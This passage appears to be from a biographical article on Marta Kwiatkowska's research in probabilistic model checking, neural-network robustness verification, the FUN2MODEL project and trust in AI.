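A smaller part of the project dealt with computing devices made of DNA. Strands of DNA bind to matching strands and can displace others, and a designer can use this to build a logic gate whose output is a released strand. The molecules meet by chance, so probabilistic model checking is a natural tool for analysing these circuits. The team studied how they work and how to design them, looking ahead to a time when silicon chips stop improving.

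### Results and use by others

In its final report to the funder, the project team judged that VERIWARE had "fully met its objectives". The software and papers support that judgement for the research, but the report mentions no manufacturer or hospital that had adopted the pacemaker tools.

Other researchers took an interest in the Oxford team's work. In *Integrated Simulation of Implantable Cardiac Pacemaker Software and Heart Models* (2014), Domenici, Bernardeschi and Masci connected a Simulink heart model to a pacemaker model in PVS, a different verification program. Mereacre helped with the heart model. The University of Oxford's *Veripace-Related Publications* lists two papers that Z. Huang, C. Fan and S. Mitra wrote with Mereacre and Kwiatkowska on verifying networks of heart cells and pacemakers. Both cases involved members of the Oxford team, so neither is fully independent use. The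 same list includes a 2015 paper on connecting pacemaker hardware to a simulated heart, which is closer to a real device than a model of the software is.

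## Neural networks, the FUN2MODEL project and her present role

A model checker for a pacemaker can start from the timing rules that engineers chose, but a neural network has no such rules. It consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a number from the numbers in the previous layer, using weights set by training on examples. A network that classifies road signs takes the pixels of a photograph, computes a score for each kind of sign, and picks the one with the highest score. Nobody can write down a full requirement for this network, because the right answer is whatever a person would see in the photograph.

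An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it. In *When to trust a self-driving car…*, Kwiatkowska (2019) showed photographs of red traffic lights that a network classified as green after a single pixel was changed, in one case with 95 per cent confidence. A robustness guarantee is a proof that no change to a particular input within a stated limit alters the network's decision.

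Suppose a very small network takes two numbers, *x* and *y*, computes the score 2*x* − *y*, and outputs "safe" if the score is positive. At the point (1, 1) the score is 1. If each input may shift by up to 0.2, the worst case is *x* = 0.8 and *y* = 1.2, where the score is still 0.4, so a verifier can certify the decision. If each may shift by up to 0.4, the worst case is *x* = 0.6 and *y* = 1.4, where the score is −0.2. The output changes, so the verifier cannot certify the decision. The decision stays the same for any limit below one third.

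### Searching a network layer by layer

Kwiatkowska's first major work on this problem, *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang et al., 2016), appeared in October 2016, six months after VERIWARE ended. She and her Oxford colleagues Huang, Sen Wang and Min Wu looked for guarantees of this kind for networks that classify images. In their method, the user picks an image, a region around it in which a human would see no change of class, and the kinds of change to consider, such as scratches or a different camera angle. The network's decision counts as safe if none of these changes alters the class anywhere in the region.

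A region contains infinitely many points, so the team's program, DLV, searched it in steps. In most of the experiments it started in the first hidden layer, directly after the input pixels. It selected the neurons whose values were furthest from the layer's average and raised or lowered them one step at a time. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true at once, then looked for a combination of these changes that altered the class. If it found one, DLV worked back to an image that would produce those values. If not, DLV moved to the next layer and searched again with finer steps.

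The search can step over a problem, as the team showed with a network that classifies points as above or below a curve. Around the point (3.59, 1.11), the network assigned the same class to all nine points of a grid in the input layer, although it assigned a different class elsewhere in the region. The grid in the first hidden layer revealed the difference. Huang and colleagues proved that the search misses nothing if the steps are small enough that the class cannot change undetected between neighbouring points. Such steps exist for digital images, because a pixel's colour values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, but a search in steps that small would take far too long.

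The number of combinations was a second obstacle, since thirty neurons that can each take two values have more than a billion. The team therefore divided the neurons into groups, called features, and assumed that the features act independently. With ten features of three neurons each, the search covers only eight combinations per feature, or 80 in all. If the assumption is wrong, the search can miss changes that cause a misclassification only in combination. The team's promise to find any misclassification that exists thus depends on conditions that nobody could confirm for a large network.

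The experiments ran on a laptop. One network, with 600,810 parameters, recognised handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy. When DLV changed up to 40 of the 21,632 values in its first hidden layer, it could check the effect through to the output and report the decision safe. For most images, though, it altered the network's classification within 100 changes. On German traffic signs, DLV took about 20 minutes to make the network classify a stop sign as a speed limit of 30. It took only seconds to make the network classify a limit of 80 as a limit of 30, with 99 per cent confidence.

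The largest network had 138 million parameters and sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. It misclassified one street sign as a bird house after DLV changed 6,346 values in the second layer, about 0.2 per cent of them. For another sign, DLV found no error with 20,000 changes, but that is well under 1 per cent of the layer, so "safe" here rules out only a small part of the possible errors.

On 500 digits, DLV at its most thorough setting found adversarial examples 98 per cent of the time, while JSMA, an existing method built only for attack, succeeded 99 per cent of the time with smaller changes to the images. But DLV also offered the chance to show that no such example exists. Reluplex, a verifier that appeared soon afterwards, needed no steps and could check a wider range of properties. However, its makers had demonstrated it on networks with only 300 neurons of the type it handled, while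 the digit network had 630,016.

### When a certificate fails

Many later verifiers calculate bounds instead of searching. Kwiatkowska (2025) explained in *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis* that such a program works out the range of values each layer can take, passes the ranges on to the next layer and checks whether the final answer can change. These methods are much faster and do best in the field's regular competition, but the ranges may be too wide.

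Suppose the first layer of a network computes *a* = *x* + *y* and *b* = *y*, and the second computes the score *a* − *b*. The input is again (1, 1), and each coordinate can shift by up to 0.4. Then *a* lies between 1.2 and 2.8, and *b* lies between 0.6 and 1.4. A verifier that keeps only these ranges must allow for the lowest *a* together with the highest *b*, a score of 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2, so it cannot certify the decision. But that combination is impossible, because the lowest *a* requires *y* to be 0.6 and the highest *b* requires it to be 1.4. The score always equals *x*, so it never falls below 0.6 and the decision is safe.

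In a single-layer network like the first example, the worst case is a real input, so a failed certificate comes with a counterexample. In a network of many layers, the error in the ranges can grow from layer to layer, so a failed certificate may mean only that the bounds were too loose. A successful certificate still proves safety, because the exaggerated worst case is at least as bad as any real one.

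### The FUN2MODEL grant

FUN2MODEL, Kwiatkowska's second ERC Advanced Grant, started on 1 October 2019. CASADOMO (2022), a Spanish trade publication, puts its budget at €2,417,891, and *Project "FUN2MODEL" data sheet*, a copy of European Union records, gives the same total cost. The data sheet gives an end date of 30 September 2024, which fits the five years Oxford announced, but CASADOMO gives September 2025. A one-year extension would explain both dates, and the Covid-19 pandemic, which began five months into the project, would have been a good reason for one.

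The name FUN2MODEL refers to the planned move from functions to models. A network that recognises images learns a function, a rule that assigns an answer to each input. Kwiatkowska wanted to model agents that have goals and beliefs, interact with others and can reason about what would happen if they acted differently. In her proposal, published by CORDIS, she described existing work on robustness as "limited to simple properties" and perception tasks. The project aimed to produce guarantees of safety, robustness and fairness for more complex decisions, and a framework based on games for several agents acting together.

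David Parker joined the project as an external collaborator. The grant paid for two doctoral students and three postdoctoral researchers, according to the University of Oxford's *Fully Funded Doctoral Studentship in conjunction with the FUN2MODEL project* (2019), but CORDIS's *From FUnction-based TO MOdel-based automated probabilistic reasoning for DEep Learning* lists ten doctoral theses, nine of them from Oxford. They include theses by Min Wu on guarantees for neural networks, Matthew Wicker on networks that express uncertainty, Emanuele La Malfa on language processing and Gabriel Santos on games.

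### How much of a region is safe

A network gets a certificate only if its answer is right for every possible input. In the first example, with shifts of up to 0.4, it fails because its answer is wrong in a small triangle in one corner of the square of possible inputs. The triangle has an area of 0.01 and the square 0.64, so the answer is right in 98.4 per cent of the square. *PREMAP* (2025), a paper by Xiyue Zhang, Benjie Wang, Kwiatkowska and Huan Zhang, presents a method for calculating such proportions in real networks.

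The method works backwards from a given answer to the set of inputs that produce it, called the preimage. Calculating this set exactly is usually impractical. A common type of neuron outputs zero if its total is negative and otherwise passes the total on. If both cases can occur in the region being examined, the calculation has to follow both. Each such neuron can double the number of cases, so 20 of them can produce more than a million. PREMAP instead bounds each neuron's output with straight lines above and below. This yields a simple shape inside the true preimage, where every input is certain to produce that answer. The program then splits the region, usually where the approximation is least accurate, and repeats the calculation on the parts. The user can stop it at any time and still have a valid result.

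Kwiatkowska described this as the first method of its kind to cope with noise in every pixel of an image and with patches that cover part of it. Her team tried patches of various sizes and positions on handwritten digits to see where a network was most vulnerable. The proportion is useful if errors arise by chance, but it is of little use against an attacker who can choose the input, because they will pick one from the other 1.6 per cent.

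The project also studied Bayesian neural networks, which have a range of likely values for each weight instead of a single one and can indicate when their predictions are uncertain. Kwiatkowska considers it too strict to require that no adversarial example exists, so for these networks her team calculates a bound on the probability that one does. They applied this method to medical images used to detect pneumonia, and she noted that it still scaled poorly to larger tasks.

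Pascale Gourdeau, Varun Kanade, Kwiatkowska and James Worrell studied whether a program can efficiently learn a rule and still apply it correctly after every small change to its inputs. They proved that only trivial rules can be learned this way without assumptions about which inputs are likely. With suitable assumptions, some simple rules can be learned too.

### Games between agents that see through a network

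VERIWARE's stochastic games assumed that a device had access to the state of the game. A self-driving car must rely on its sensors and software, and the software may be wrong. Rui Yan, Santos, Gethin Norman, Parker and Kwiatkowska therefore included a neural network in the game model. The network assigns the surroundings one of a fixed number of labels, and the agent chooses its action based on that label.

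One of their examples is a car looking for a parking space. The car can be at any point on a plane, but the network outputs only a square on a grid, and near the edges it may output the wrong one. PRISM's usual method needs a finite list of states, and here there are infinitely many positions. However, the network divides the plane into patches and gives the same output everywhere within a patch. The program can therefore calculate with patches instead of points, and it divides them further as it calculates more steps ahead. For the common type of neuron described above, the patches have straight edges, which makes them easy to store.

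In a second example, a car approaches a pedestrian. The researchers trained a network on video to predict from two successive positions whether the pedestrian intends to cross. The car can speed up or slow down, and the pedestrian can cross or turn back. To cover the worst case, the researchers assume that the pedestrian knows the full situation and is trying to cause a crash, while the car tries to avoid one. The program computes a strategy for the car that takes the network's errors into account. The result applies only to that network, so a newly trained one would require a new calculation.

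By March 2024 the project had also studied trust between people and machines, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*. Volunteers played a well-known trust game from economics against a program that used the team's model of human decision-making. Other work dealt with robots that account for a person's trust when planning their movements.

In 2025 Kwiatkowska studied a different danger, that people might manipulate an AI system by lying about what they want. Companies commonly train AI systems on human ratings. Suppose three people want answers of two, four and nine paragraphs, and the system settles on the average, five. If the third person asks for fifteen, the average rises to seven, closer to the nine that person wants. A system that chose the middle request would settle on four in both cases, so the third person would gain nothing by lying. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement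 Learning from Human Feedback*, Thomas Kleine Buening, Jiarui Gan, Debmalya Mandal and Kwiatkowska looked for training methods under which nobody gains by lying. According to Kwiatkowska, existing methods lack this property. The paper's method has it approximately, and its results approach the best possible as the numbers of people and ratings grow.

### Her views on trust in AI

Kwiatkowska has spoken in public about trust in machines since at least 2017, when she gave a Hay Festival talk called "When to Trust a Robot…". She thinks that people can trust machines too much or too little. Science in Poland's *Will we trust autonomous cars?* reports that at a conference in Cambridge she described drivers who nearly panic when the car steers itself, and others who doze off at the wheel against the manufacturer's instructions. She also asked how far a car should trust its driver, since some people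 test a car by giving it foolish commands.

Kwiatkowska proposes proof as the remedy for misplaced trust. According to the Royal Society's summary of her Milner Award lecture, *When to trust a self-driving car* (2018), she discussed how to ensure that learning systems behave correctly in situations they never met in training. In slides based on the lecture, she asked how accidents could happen if a system is 99.9 per cent accurate, and answered under the heading "It's about provable guarantees!" Even with 99.9 per cent accuracy, a car that classifies ten images a second makes a mistake every 100 seconds on average, and the accuracy figure doesn't show which images it gets wrong.

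She put the case more cautiously in her keynote "Provably Robust Artificial Intelligence? A Formal Methods Perspective", given in October 2025 at ECAI, the European conference on artificial intelligence. According to the abstract in ECAI's *Keynote Speakers*, formal verification techniques are "well placed to provide the needed assurance" against attacks and strategic behaviour.

The Polish interviewer Maciej Kawecki asked her about AI more generally. According to TubeGraph's machine-generated summary of the conversation, she compared self-driving taxis to early aviation, which governments began to regulate after accidents in the 1920s. She also mentioned that taxis in San Francisco stop in situations they cannot handle, and so can block an ambulance. She doubted that language models were becoming conscious, and expected human-like intelligence to take much longer than five to ten years.

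The taxis illustrate a common objection to her programme. An engineer could correctly prove that a car always stops when in doubt, but that would not make the car safe for the patient in the ambulance. Similarly, a robustness guarantee shows that a network's answer stays the same near one input, but not that the answer is right or that the next one will be. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) makes the related point that a strict division into safe and unsafe treats a marginal lapse like a grave one. Another difficulty is that the strongest proofs are for networks far smaller than the largest in use.

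Kwiatkowska accepts much of this. In a talk in May 2025, she named complex networks and complex properties as major unsolved challenges and said the use of certification was lagging behind as models grew. She wanted methods that handle meaningful changes to a scene instead of changes to pixels. She also said that verification is only one part of the validation process that safety needs. This answers the charge of claiming too much, but it remains unclear whether proofs can scale to the systems people actually use. She argues for continuing the work because some failures are avoidable. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) argued that AI needs suitable assurance techniques to reduce the harm from such failures.

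### Posts and projects in late 2026

Kwiatkowska remains Professor of Computing Systems at Oxford and a Fellow of Trinity College. She also holds a part-time chair at the Institute of Computer Science of the Polish Academy of Sciences. According to the Royal Society, she sits on its Council until November 2027 and on its Investment Committee until the end of that year. In January 2026 she became chair of one of its research appointment panels, a post that runs to December 2028. She served from 2019 on the society's group on digital technology and the planet, whose term ended in October 2026.

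In October 2025, a biography on the University of Oxford website listed her as Associate Head of the Mathematical, Physical and Life Sciences Division. The post was not on her Oxford staff page in May 2026 or in her Royal Society entry that August. She may have given it up, but both profiles are short and could have omitted it.

Besides the ERC grant, three newer projects supported her research in 2025. One is a British research hub on the mathematical foundations of intelligence, which calls itself an "Erlangen Programme" for AI. The name refers to the German mathematician Felix Klein's proposal, made at Erlangen in 1872, to classify geometries by their symmetries. The others are ELSA, a European network for secure and safe AI, and FAIR, a British project on the responsible use of AI in financial services.
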